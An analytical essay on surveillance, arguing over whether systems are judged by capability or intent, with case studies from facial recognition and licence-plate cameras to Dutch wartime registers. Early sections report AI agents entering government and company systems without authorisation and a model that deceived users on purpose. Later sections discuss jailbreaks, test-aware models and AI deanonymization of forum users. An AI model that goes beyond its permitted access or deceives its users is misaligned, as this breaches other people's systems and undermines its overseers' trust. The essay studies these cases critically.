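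OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of some internal program files and settings. Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but didn't report it until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reported that the company's agents had also got into the websites of a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department.

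The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the direct implications were minor but that the incident was "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His department, PM&C, reviewed the government's response in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The department judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures for malicious cyber activity were good but did not suit a novel incident of this kind.

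In Kyle's case, set in a fictional company, the AI had permission to read the emails but then used them to cause harm. In the Australian Medicare case, the agent had no permission to enter, but there is no sign that anyone used the data to hurt people. A privacy rule about use would have caught only the first case.

### Whether "intent" is the right word

Nobody seems to have wanted to harm Australians. OpenAI's purpose was research, and the agent's goal, as far as its conduct reveals one, was to finish the task. The agent did intend to get the data in the weak sense that it pursued a result and tried a second source when the first failed. But when people accuse a burglar of intent, they usually mean that the burglar knew the house was off limits, or at least didn't care. The agent's assignment, which was about medical spending, is poor evidence that it knew the data was off limits or didn't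 care whether it was.

Everyday language makes this harder to see. When another OpenAI agent hacked a start-up in July, Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* described it as having gone "rogue", which suggests rebellion. OpenAI's own phrase, "misaligned model activity", is more neutral. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, explain that it means AI systems behaving in undesired ways, which covers mistakes as well as deliberate schemes. Intent would be easier to attribute to a model that deceives deliberately. Smalley and Greig report that, in the same week as the apology, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to deceive users on purpose.

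A defender of the goals thesis can still say that the agent's goals were at fault, because a well-designed agent would want to respect other people's property as well as find the figures. Anthropic came to a similar view of its own models in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after the models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

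That diagnosis seems reasonable, but it risks being circular. If every undesired action counts as proof of a bad goal, the goals thesis can never be wrong, and nobody can use it to predict harm. To be useful, it needs evidence about goals that is independent of the harm, such as behaviour in other situations or measurements from inside the model. Developers are still struggling to get such evidence.

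OpenAI's main remedies didn't depend on settling the question. It blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gave the agents stored copies of web pages instead. It also improved its monitoring so that similar activity would now alert staff. Aviv Nahum, a co-founder of Above Security, put the capability thesis in engineering terms when he told Smalley and Greig that you should not rely on a system to contain itself.

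The Australian government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which its review suggested. It would apply to a company whose AI model engages in harmful conduct if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions rather than on what the AI was trying to do. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". He was comparing a capable agent to a gun, which its owner has to handle carefully even though it has no intentions.

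### Whose goals the AI serves

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that if developers solve these problems and can make an AI reliably do what its operators want, one danger will decrease and another will increase. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. Because of instrumental convergence, an AGI whose goals differ from its designers' might take control of humanity. A would-be dictator couldn't carry out a long plan with such an AI, because it would keep pursuing something else, but an AGI that shares its operators' goals would let them take control themselves.

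The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the second danger follows from the definition of alignment, since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They argue that the tradeoff is not logically necessary, because it depends on whose goals the AI shares. An AI that serves only an interior ministry has no reason to care about anybody outside it, but one that serves everyone whose interests matter morally would not ignore any of those interests.

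They do think it is likely in practice. Companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty are as valuable to a secret police force as to a hospital, because any employer benefits from an analyst who follows instructions and doesn't make things up. Training for harmlessness is supposed to prevent such misuse, but the same techniques can also instil other values. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced one of these techniques, acknowledges that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

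The expected-harm model can show roughly when obedience helps. Suppose an AI does what its operators want with probability *a* and otherwise follows goals of its own. Let *p* be the chance of misuse when it follows its own goals, and *q* the chance that its operators would misuse it. Then

expected harm = harm the capability allows × [(1 − *a*) × *p* + *a* × *q*]

Suppose misuse of a surveillance system would cause 100 units of harm, and the chance of misuse is 50% (*p*) when the AI acts on its own goals and 10% (*q*) when it obeys its operators. An AI that never obeys its operators causes 50 units of expected harm. An AI that obeys 90% of the time causes 14 units, and one that obeys 99% of the time causes 10.4, of which 9.9 come from the operators. Perfect obedience would still leave 10 units. If the operators were as likely to misuse the system as the AI, making the AI more obedient would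 not reduce the expected harm.

The figures are invented, and the formula leaves out a complication that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise. Partial alignment could leave both risks in place, with an AI obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order but still liable to seize power for itself. They also think an AI could be aligned well enough not to take over but not be a convenient tool for people who want to.

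### An AI that refuses

One proposal for getting that better combination is to build AI that refuses to help with illegitimate surveillance or seizures of power, as clerks and soldiers sometimes have. Watching a whole population used to take many people to open letters and listen to telephone calls, and any of them could decline, warn the target or do the job badly. An AI that does all their work removes this check on the government unless it can refuse too. In the example above, an AI that refused 80% of illegitimate orders would cut the operators' share of expected harm from 9.9 units to about 2.

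Developers already train for something similar. Kutasov and colleagues use advice chats to teach Claude how to respond to people who are tempted to evade oversight. Another part of the training gives Claude instructions that present a harmful request as acceptable. This is good preparation, because a government is likely to justify its surveillance by citing a warrant or a terrorist plot, even when the surveillance is illegitimate.

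But an AI can have trouble checking such a story, whereas a clerk can at least read a newspaper and talk to the neighbours. In Kyle's case, the trained model accepted the wipe partly because it read in the emails that the chief executive had endorsed it and that somebody had briefed the security team, but anyone who could forge the emails could have forged the approval too.

Refusals may also be easy to remove. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that users keep finding "jailbreaks", inputs that get around a model's safety training, and that a small amount of further training can overwrite it. Any user can attempt a jailbreak, but retraining requires more access, and whoever holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can change nearly everything about it. Refusal therefore restrains ordinary customers better than it restrains a state with its own copy of the model. This is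 a serious weakness in a safeguard against state surveillance. Human refusal has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a general can't change soldiers' consciences as quickly as a state can retrain a model.

Another objection is that an AI that can effectively refuse orders it judges illegitimate is itself an unelected and unaccountable power. It might refuse a lawful search for a kidnapped child because it misread the warrant. An official whose clerk refuses can ask another clerk, but if every office uses the same model, a single mistaken judgement stops them all. The company that trained the model would also gain something like a veto over an elected government. Anthropic already exercises a more visible kind of veto when it prohibits mass profiling in its contracts.

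Refusing, however, is a limited sort of power. An AI that only declines can't make anyone do anything, and officials remain free to do the work themselves or find another system. Much depends on how the AI refuses. An AI that sabotaged the search or lied about the results would take far more power for itself. When Kutasov and colleagues generated their examples of good behaviour in traps, the most effective instructions told the AI to object openly to unjust rules and argue for changing them, but to leave the final decision to humans.

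This answer is good for an office assistant that its employer can replace, but much weaker for the equipped guardian, which controls all the nanobots. If the guardian declines to look for the kidnapped child, nobody else can use the nanobots to search, so its refusal is final.

Even an ordinary AI system's goals may not reliably protect against tyranny. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match people's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as people's goals change. A dynamically aligned AI would keep serving its government if that government became tyrannical. A statically aligned one might refuse, but it might equally resist a legitimate change of policy or engineers trying to correct a mistake in its values. Developers could try to build an AI that refuses bad orders but accepts retraining. However, the people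 who can retrain it can also remove its refusals, so this safeguard offers little protection if those people also give the orders.

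## The argument that devices and data access are dangerous in themselves

An AI's good values protect people only as long as whoever can retrain it leaves those values alone, so defenders of the capability thesis object to the equipment itself. But many people think equipment can't be objectionable in itself, because tools are morally neutral. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, gives the usual example of a knife, which can be used to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one.

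### Whether tools are neutral

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality of technology in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). He defined a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. He argued that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, we could find them by examining the artefacts, and we can't. He also suspected that people who blame technology are trying to avoid blame themselves. On his view, if a police officer uses a database to stalk a former partner, the fault lies with the officer.

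Pitt was arguing partly against Langdon Winner, whose "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) held that some artefacts favour particular political arrangements. Winner's best-known example is the bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses made them too low for buses so that Black people who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. Pitt asked where on the blueprint anyone could see the racism. He argued that the height of a bridge is just a number, like the depth of the roadbed, and that the same bridges would have kept nobody out if bus makers had responded by selling lower buses.

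Historians dispute Winner's account of Moses, but another of his examples doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A state that owns an atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command to control it, so the bomb favours hierarchy regardless of who built it or why. Worldwide surveillance machinery may well be similar. Somebody has to control it, which puts everyone else in a weaker position even if the designers were committed to democracy.

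Miller thinks that people can find values in artefacts, though it takes some reasoning as well as looking. He proposes a test. An artefact embodies a value if it has a function that serves the value, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and has no other reasonable justification for those features. His examples include city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. (A manufacturer might say that the bars help older people stand up, so the test can be hard to apply.)

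Pitt also argued that even if technology embodies values, this is trivial, because all human decisions involve values. Miller replies that values built into physical structures outlast the people who chose them. American attitudes to race have changed a great deal since Moses's day, but if Winner is right, the bridges still keep the buses out. Miller also points out that arms companies avoid blame by calling their products neutral.

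Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds Miller's criticisms of Pitt unconvincing but rejects neutrality for a different reason. Describing a bridge as bricks and pavement leaves out what makes it a bridge, which is that somebody made it to do something. Researchers can discover an artefact's functions, and Heyndels counts unintended harmful functions as well as intended ones. Heyndels notes that neutrality, as philosophers usually discuss it, is the claim that no artefact could embody a moral value. A single counterexample would refute that claim but would not show whether nanobots embody a moral value.

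Miller's test gives a mixed result for nanobots. The equipped guardian's machines have to be small to find tumours early, so their size has an innocent justification. Making them impossible to find or switch off is harder to justify. A medical nanobot could signal a detector in the patient's home and stop working when the patient told it to, and it would still find tumours just as well in everyone who wanted it to.

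The capability thesis can hold even if Pitt is right that tools have no purposes, because a tool can still make some acts easy, hidden and hard to prevent. Suppose a locksmith fits every house in a town with a lock that opens to the same key. The key has no purpose, but burglary is now easier and leaves no broken window, and householders can't prevent it by locking their doors. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies makes a similar point about guns. A gun can't fire itself, but its presence raises the odds that somebody will get shot. The article adds that autonomous weapons can kill by themselves, so the slogan that guns don't kill people fits them even less well.

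It is less certain whether a tool also changes what its owner wants. Miller carried a rifle for about three years of military service, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero, and knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger. The capability thesis is easier to defend if it rests on what tools make easy, which varies less with the owner's temperament.

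### What is special about nanobots

The nanobots in the thought experiment are invisible, present everywhere, impossible to opt out of, and able to act as well as sense. Each of these features makes a different kind of abuse easier. Ordinary technology already has most of these features to some extent.

| Feature | What it makes easier | What else has it |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | Watching people who would otherwise object or take precautions | Hidden microphones, spyware on phones, purchased records |
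| Everywhere | Watching everybody and choosing targets later | Phones and dense camera networks, in part |
| Impossible to opt out of | Watching people who refuse | Cameras with facial recognition, compulsory government records |
| Able to act | Harming or controlling people without sending anyone | Drones and remotely controlled locks, but hardly anything inside the body |

People can't complain about surveillance they don't know about, so invisible surveillance removes a check on whoever controls it. Police who follow the wrong person in a marked car, by contrast, will soon receive complaints.

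Recording everyone removes the need to choose targets in advance. Detectives who can follow only one person must first have a reason to suspect that person. If nanobots record everyone, whoever controls them can decide next year whom to suspect and then go back through the recordings.

Even if the controller offered a right to opt out, it would be hard to make it work. Selinger and Hartzog (2019) argue in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* that consent is a broken way to regulate facial surveillance, partly because individuals can't see what risks they are accepting. Nanobots would make this worse, because a family that agreed to have them at home would also be agreeing on behalf of every visitor and everyone the family talked about at dinner.

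Only the power to sense and act inside the body depends on the machines being nanobots. A government could achieve much of the rest with phones, cameras and purchased records. The capability thesis is therefore mostly about what a system can do, and a law that banned only very small machines would miss most of what the thesis's defenders fear. The power to act inside the body is still an important exception, because people can hide their opinions from a camera by keeping quiet, but this would not protect them from a machine that could change their mood.

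### The premises

The argument for the capability thesis has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Surveillance capability lowers the cost of abuse.
2. People outside the system cannot verify its controller's intent.
3. Intent can change faster than anyone can remove the infrastructure.
4. So people should judge a surveillance system by its capability.

More capable technology lowers the cost of good uses of surveillance too. Nanobots that make it cheap to watch dissidents also make it cheap to find kidnapped children. But police will already pay a great deal to find a kidnapped child, and would seldom pay as much to learn who attended a small demonstration. When surveillance becomes cheaper, most of the additional surveillance will be of the kind that wasn't worth paying for before. This is a good reason for suspicion, though some of the new uses would be valuable, such as scanning everyone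 for tumours every day, which nobody would pay for at today's prices.

Intent is hard to verify in AI models, some of which could tell that they were being tested. It is also hard to verify in human controllers, since a minister can easily make promises while keeping plans that are hard to inspect. But this difficulty supports judging capability instead only if outsiders can see capability more clearly than intent. That is often true of street cameras, which people can count, but not of invisible nanobots, so the argument is weaker in the case that prompted it.

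The claim about speed is probably the most important. An election can change a government's intentions in a day, and an engineer can replace the AI that runs a system even faster. Infrastructure takes longer to change. Miller gives the example of the New York subway. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people fairly easily, but doing so now would require extensive digging and moving water pipes and cables. He also mentions 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks that still helped control American nuclear weapons in 2016.

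Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone with bad intentions takes control of a surveillance system. If its owners can dismantle it within a year, the chance that such a person ever controls it is about 5%. If dismantling takes 20 years, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The system that takes longer to dismantle is therefore much more dangerous to build, even though the risk in any one year is the same.

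However, parts of a surveillance system can change quickly. An administrator can cancel passwords in minutes and delete a database in an afternoon, as long as nobody has kept a copy. The premise applies better to fixed sensors and data that has already spread than to data access.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which show only that people should not rely on a controller's present intentions when deciding whether to build a system. Intentions still matter once the system exists. People living among nanobots that nobody can remove have good reason to care whether the guardian or the tyrant is in charge. The capability thesis is therefore more convincing as advice to people who can still choose whether to build the system.

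### The case against facial recognition

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog apply this kind of reasoning to an existing technology, facial recognition software, which identifies people by comparing a picture of a face with a database of pictures. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), they call it "the most dangerous surveillance tool ever invented" and want the police to stop using it altogether.

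They begin by answering people who regard facial recognition as a new kind of fingerprinting. Taking a fingerprint normally requires contact, but a camera can photograph a whole crowd from a distance without anyone noticing. People can wear gloves without attracting much attention, but a covered face often looks suspicious. At the time, the FBI could search about 640 million photographs, including driving licence and passport pictures, but had only 145 million fingerprint records. The company Clearview AI had collected three billion faces from the internet without asking anybody. Software can also use a face to estimate more than identity, such as someone's age or emotions.

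Selinger and Hartzog argue that perfect accuracy might make facial recognition more harmful, because people in power would find it irresistible and use it more often. They also stress that the technology shows the greatest bias against women and people of colour. Critics often concentrate on its mistakes, which are serious. In January 2020, one led police in Detroit to wrongly arrest Robert Williams for robbery, in front of his wife and young daughters, and hold him for almost 30 hours.

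More accurate software could still lead to more mistakes if police used it on more people. Suppose software wrongly identifies 1 person in 100 and police use it on 10,000 people a year, which produces 100 mistakes. If engineers cut the error rate to 1 in 1,000 and police respond by using it on a million people a year, it will make 1,000 mistakes. It will also identify 999,000 people correctly, and the danger of those identifications depends on what police do with them. Williams himself said he didn't want officers coming to his daughters' door because a camera had recorded his daughters at a protest the government disliked.

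Some of the harm that Selinger and Hartzog describe doesn't require the police to do anything. If people expect cameras to identify them, they may stay away from protests or places of worship. Good intentions would not prevent this unless people believed in them. But a fake camera could have the same effect, so this harm comes from what people believe cameras can do, whether or not they can do it.

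The two writers base this argument on an idea they call obscurity. Information is obscure when it is hard to find or interpret, even if it isn't secret. In an essay published by the Schirn, an art gallery in Frankfurt, they explain that attitudes to showing one's face in public developed when it was hard to identify most strangers. People have limited memories and meet a limited number of others, so anyone could more or less go unrecognized in public. This protection arose without a law, so it can disappear without lawmakers repealing anything.

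In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog extends the argument to uses that seem benign. These can get people used to the technology, and current American law then does little to stop more intrusive uses. This is a prediction about how people will behave once they have the technology, not a claim that the technology itself causes oppression. A society with better laws might behave differently.

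The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would condemn telephones and hospital records. A telephone network lets a government listen to private conversations. Hospital records contain people's intimate secrets, last for decades, and are almost impossible to opt out of without giving up medical care. Nobody can be sure what future governments will want to do with either. *Law Enforcement’s Pairing of Facial Recognition Technology with Body-Worn Cameras* quotes a similar objection from the chief executive of Axon, which makes police body cameras. He said that some police forces use batons and guns abusively, but that it is "too blunt" to write tools off because of a risk of misuse.

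Selinger and Hartzog answer that facial recognition is an unusual case. In *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government*, Hartzog describes it as too pernicious for regulation to protect people adequately. Telephones and hospital records are valuable enough to keep, and rules about wiretaps and medical confidentiality make them tolerable, but Selinger and Hartzog see no future in which people are better off overall with facial recognition. Stark (2019) argues similarly in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*. Plutonium has a few specialised uses, such as powering instruments on space probes, but its dangers justify very tight control.

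The two writers don't treat every dangerous collection of data this way. They have welcomed a proposal that would make data brokers, the companies that compile and sell personal details, remove a victim's information after a single request. The proposal would not abolish the trade.

This answer does exempt the telephone, but it changes the argument. Besides judging facial recognition by its capability, Selinger and Hartzog are now weighing its benefits and estimating whether rules would work, and people can reasonably disagree with them about both. For example, a parent whose missing child the police found with facial recognition may not accept that its benefits are small.

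The answer is also harder to apply to nanobots. The equipped guardian finds tumours, fires and kidnappings, so its machines' benefits are more like a hospital's than plutonium's. But if nobody can find the machines or switch them off, nobody can enforce rules about them. An advocate of a ban would have to say that some tools are too dangerous to have even though they would save many lives. That may be right, but the case against facial recognition doesn't establish it, because it rests on the claim that the technology isn't worth having.

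### What surveillance costs

Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what American police would pay to follow a suspect by different methods. Their estimates for pursuit on foot or by car assume a team of five officers. The last column below is the hourly cost multiplied by the 672 hours in 28 days.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
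|---|---|---|
| Secret pursuit by car | $275 | $184,800 |
| Secret pursuit on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| GPS tracker on the suspect's car, used for 28 days | $0.36 | About $240 |

The police could track about 760 people with GPS for the price of following one person by car for four weeks. A police chief who would never have approved following 760 people by car might approve the trackers, without becoming any more hostile to the public. The figures also show how much the cost of officers' time used to protect people from surveillance.

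A GPS tracker records only where a car goes, so somebody still has to work out what the journeys mean. Until recently, somebody also had to interpret the enormous amount of text people write online. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have made that work much cheaper.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify people from what they had written. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose profiles had linked to their real identities. After removing the names and links, they gave what remained to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and when it offered a name, it was right about 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

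They also tried matching accounts in one collection of text with accounts in another. A language model picked out clues to each person's identity, a search found the most likely matches, and a model then compared those candidates in detail. At 90% precision, the method found up to 68% of the true matches in some tests, while the best older method found almost none.

Suppose a government used such an agent on 100,000 anonymous accounts that had criticised it. At the same prices and success rates, it would spend between $100,000 and $400,000, correctly name about 67,000 of the critics, and wrongly accuse about 7,400 people. The true success rate might well be lower, because users who once linked their accounts to their real names may have been less careful about what they wrote than people with something to fear. But even a much lower rate would identify thousands of people for about the price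 of following one or two suspects by car for a month.

A patient investigator could have done everything the agent in the study did with the same posts. The posts were already public, but the people who wrote them were protected because hardly anyone would spend hours investigating each person. An account of surveillance that covers only sensors, or only secrets, leaves out the loss of this protection.

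### Surveillance without new sensors

An agency can use only as much information as it can both collect and analyse. Suppose it records a million hours of conversation a year but has only enough staff to listen to 10,000 hours, or 1%. Doubling the number of microphones would not increase the amount its staff could listen to, but software that can understand speech would let it analyse all million hours without adding any microphones.

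Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that intelligence agencies have already collected more data than they could analyse. Ball worked on the *Guardian*'s reports about the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's director wanted to "collect it all", but the agency could not analyse so much data in real time. When Congress asked for successes, according to Ball, the only one it could cite was a case involving a single $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. London's many cameras also threatened people less than they might have, because nobody watched most of the footage.

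Ball describes how existing technology could break up a protest movement. Anyone who has even once used a social media account to log in to a delivery service has linked that account to a home address. A government could buy that record, use AI to work out who knows whom, and load the organisers' faces into its cameras before the protest began. The scenario is hypothetical, but as Ball points out, it requires no future invention, so whether it happens now depends on policy and budgets.

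The same cameras can also carry out a different kind of surveillance when somebody changes the software. Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, notes that when an operator adds facial recognition to video surveillance, the footage is no longer anonymous, and the operator can combine it into detailed psychological profiles. In a newspaper article that Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier: Banning Facial Recognition Isn't Enough* reproduces in part, the security expert Bruce Schneier divides mass surveillance into identification (roughly, working out who people are), correlation (linking records about them) and discrimination (treating them differently as a result). Facial recognition is only one way of identifying people, so Selinger and Hartzog's ban would leave much of the capability in place.

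Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*. He warned that powerful AI can assemble records that seem harmless separately into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and pointed out that the American government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over how it could use his company's AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the dispute was more about personalities and politics than policy. He may be right about the dispute, but that doesn't affect Amodei's point about combining records.

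It is harder to find out how far governments have gone. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), which concentrates on the United Kingdom, found that intelligence agencies appear to use AI both to collect huge amounts of public and private data and to interpret it. The software can probably tell how people feel about a subject, work out who knows whom, predict where people will go and pick out targets. The campaign group thinks this may be as big a change in surveillance as the public's adoption of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s.

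Privacy International had to piece this together from leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public statements, so its cautious wording is appropriate. Some of the evidence is fairly direct. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, the American and British foreign intelligence services, said publicly that they were using AI for tasks including summarising material and finding key information in "a sea of data". But nobody outside the agencies can say how well the tools work or how many people they affect. This makes the capability thesis hard to apply in practice. It holds that people should judge systems by their capability because intent is hidden, but an agency can keep capability secret too, which leaves outsiders to guess at both.

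Researchers have more evidence when a system's design is partly public. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that democracies and autocracies shared similar features that help authoritarian practices, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to vary significantly with the type of government. The shared features included central stores of administrative data that the authorities repurposed for law enforcement or political punishment, and human checks that failed because users didn't follow the rules.

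This gives the capability thesis some support, since governments with very different stated aims ended up with similarly dangerous systems. But Sania and colleagues chose controversial systems, and six cases can't show how often surveillance goes wrong. They also blame choices by developers, administrators and users, and write that AI does not originate authoritarian practices, although it can extend their reach and make them cheaper. Two agencies with the same cameras and official purpose could pose quite different dangers if only one deleted its data on time and kept a proper log of searches.

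Better analysis can also make old recordings dangerous. Someone who complained about the government on the phone in 2010 could reasonably assume that no one would ever listen to the recording, if there was one. Software can now search it along with millions of others. The speaker can't go back and be more careful, and whoever made the recording may have had no interest in their opinions.

The harm allowed by ordinary cameras and records, set earlier at 5 units in the expected-harm model, therefore rises whenever someone writes better software, even if the controller's goals stay the same and nobody installs another sensor. A tyrant without nanobots might come much closer to the equipped tyrant's power just by waiting.

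It also makes the capability thesis harder to apply. People will underestimate the danger of a database if they consider only what current software can do with it, but if they consider what any future software might do, almost every lasting record looks dangerous, including the hospital records that Selinger and Hartzog's answer was supposed to exempt. A hospital can't treat people without keeping records, but it can decide how long to keep them and whether to connect them to anything else.

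## Surveillance systems that change hands or purpose

The capability thesis relies heavily on the premise that the intentions behind a surveillance system can change faster than anyone can remove it. They can change in four ways: a new government or owner can take over the system, the same owner can find a new purpose for it, an insider can misuse it, or someone can steal it or its data. At least one case of each is well documented, including the builders' original aims.

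### The Dutch population registers

In the 1930s, Dutch officials built a register that followed every resident "from cradle to grave". *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes that phrase from H. W. Methorst, director of the national statistics office, who in 1938 expected the register to simplify municipal administration and help social research.

Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who ran the population registration office, had adapted its system to create special registers of Jews and Roma. The occupiers also ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that hardly anyone refused. Of the 160,820 people who registered, the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jewish. Officials copied the details into the population register and made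 a separate card index for the German agency that chose whom to deport.

Only 27% of the Jews in the Netherlands survived the occupation, compared with 60% in Belgium and 75% in France. Historians disagree about how much of the difference the population registers explain. J. C. H. Blom put most weight on the efficiency of Dutch officials, especially the almost complete registration of the population and the hard-to-forge identity cards. He gave less weight to causes such as the lack of forests to hide in and a tradition of deference to authority.

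Croes and Peter Tammes tested such explanations by comparing places within the Netherlands. They matched wartime lists of Jewish residents in 306 municipalities against a book that names the dead. About 20% of Jewish residents survived in the province of Drenthe and 51% in Utrecht. Officials had registered Jews the same way everywhere, so registration can't account for these differences. Croes points instead to how fiercely the German security police and their Dutch helpers hunted for people in hiding. They caught at least 12,000 of them, compared with at most 8,240 caught in Belgium, where roughly as many people had hidden. In Utrecht, Dutch detectives did most of the hunting with little supervision. They started late and left many people unharmed, sometimes for money.

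Croes concludes that registration cannot explain the low national survival rate either, which goes further than the evidence allows. A factor present throughout a country can't explain why survival varied from town to town, but it might explain why the national rate was lower than in other countries. Good identity cards may also have helped the police find people in hiding. The registers probably made the persecution easier, though many other factors affected how many people died.

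As a further argument for the registers' importance, Seltzer and Anderson write that Jewish refugees died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, probably because the refugees avoided registering. This looks doubtful, since the US Holocaust Memorial Museum counts some 25,000 refugees from the German Reich among those who registered, and Croes found no national difference in survival between Dutch and German Jews.

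### Democratic decay

The Netherlands lost its democracy to an invasion, but a country can also lose its democracy from within. The philosopher Peter Königs argues in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy* (2022) that this possibility is a reason to worry about surveillance even in established democracies.

Königs points out that governments use surveillance to enforce laws. Enforcement is coercive, because a person who keeps refusing to pay a fine will eventually go to prison. A government therefore needs a moral right to enforce its laws, which philosophers call legitimacy. Most people think democratic procedures can provide it. But if a democracy decays, its procedures will at some point stop providing legitimacy, while the cameras and records remain. The government could then use the cameras and records to enforce laws it has no right to enforce or, in the worst case, to persecute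 dissidents.

The argument holds even if no one has bad intentions today. Königs would even welcome surveillance by an imaginary state that could never misuse it. He also suggests that existing surveillance systems could help a democracy turn into a tyranny, because it is easier to persecute opponents when the government already knows who they are.

A tyrant who would build a surveillance system anyway can still act sooner by inheriting one. When the Germans ordered a new registration in 1941, the card index took months, even with a modern population register and 25 extra typists. The security police found this so slow that they demanded lists directly from local authorities. A government that started with nothing would probably have taken longer, and people can use a delay to hide or leave.

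Königs grants that other considerations can outweigh his objections to surveillance. A country with strong courts and a serious terrorist threat might reasonably accept some risk of decay.

### Licence-plate cameras

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes other than those it was built for, and it can happen without a change of owner. Flock Safety is an American company whose roadside cameras photograph every passing car and record its number plate, make, colour, time and place. Maass (2026), in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, explains that the system instantly compares each plate with lists of vehicles the police are looking for.

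Flock's early customers included homeowner associations as well as police departments, according to *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System* (Stanley, 2022). When Ridgeland, Mississippi, installed Flock's cameras, its police chief said they helped solve cases from "theft to crimes of violence".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. A later EFF analysis (2026) found that police often searched for much pettier reasons. School police in Buford, Georgia, a district of about 6,000 pupils, ran more than 375 searches in 15 months, over half of all their searches, to check whether families lived there. Officers at 26 agencies, including Ridgeland's, used the network to look into noise complaints.

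Other searches could have had more serious consequences. An official in Texas searched 83,345 cameras with the note "had an abortion, search for female". Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported that police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 searches related to protests in 2025. Stanley (2025) noted in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* that local officers also ran national searches for ICE, the federal immigration agency.

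EFF campaigns against these cameras, and its figures depend on the reasons officers typed for their searches. When EFF asked about an entry reading "Employment Background", the police chief of Davidson, North Carolina, called it a poor choice of words and said the search concerned a possible violation of a protective order. Vague entries could also hide improper searches. EFF found hundreds of searches related to protests, about 0.01% of the total or less, but a single search can trace a driver across most of the country.

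Flock's software has also taken on new functions. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, it now apparently analyses driving patterns to flag people as suspicious. Police using the older functions started with a vehicle that already interested them.

### Misuse by insiders

An employee can misuse a system even if its owner and official purpose stay the same. The NSA's inspector general (2013) sent a senator a list of 12 confirmed cases of intentional misuse since January 2003. The agency's collection systems exist to gather foreign intelligence, but most of the 12 people used them to spy on partners or former partners. One employee monitored nine foreign women's phone numbers over about five years. A member of the military looked up six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend on his first day with access.

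Audits exposed four of the cases, including the ex-girlfriend's, which was discovered within four days. Five others were discovered through the employees' own admissions or lie-detector tests, in one case seven years after the search. Twelve cases in more than a decade is few for such a large agency, but since so many were discovered through confessions, others probably went undetected. Seven of the employees resigned or retired before the agency disciplined them.

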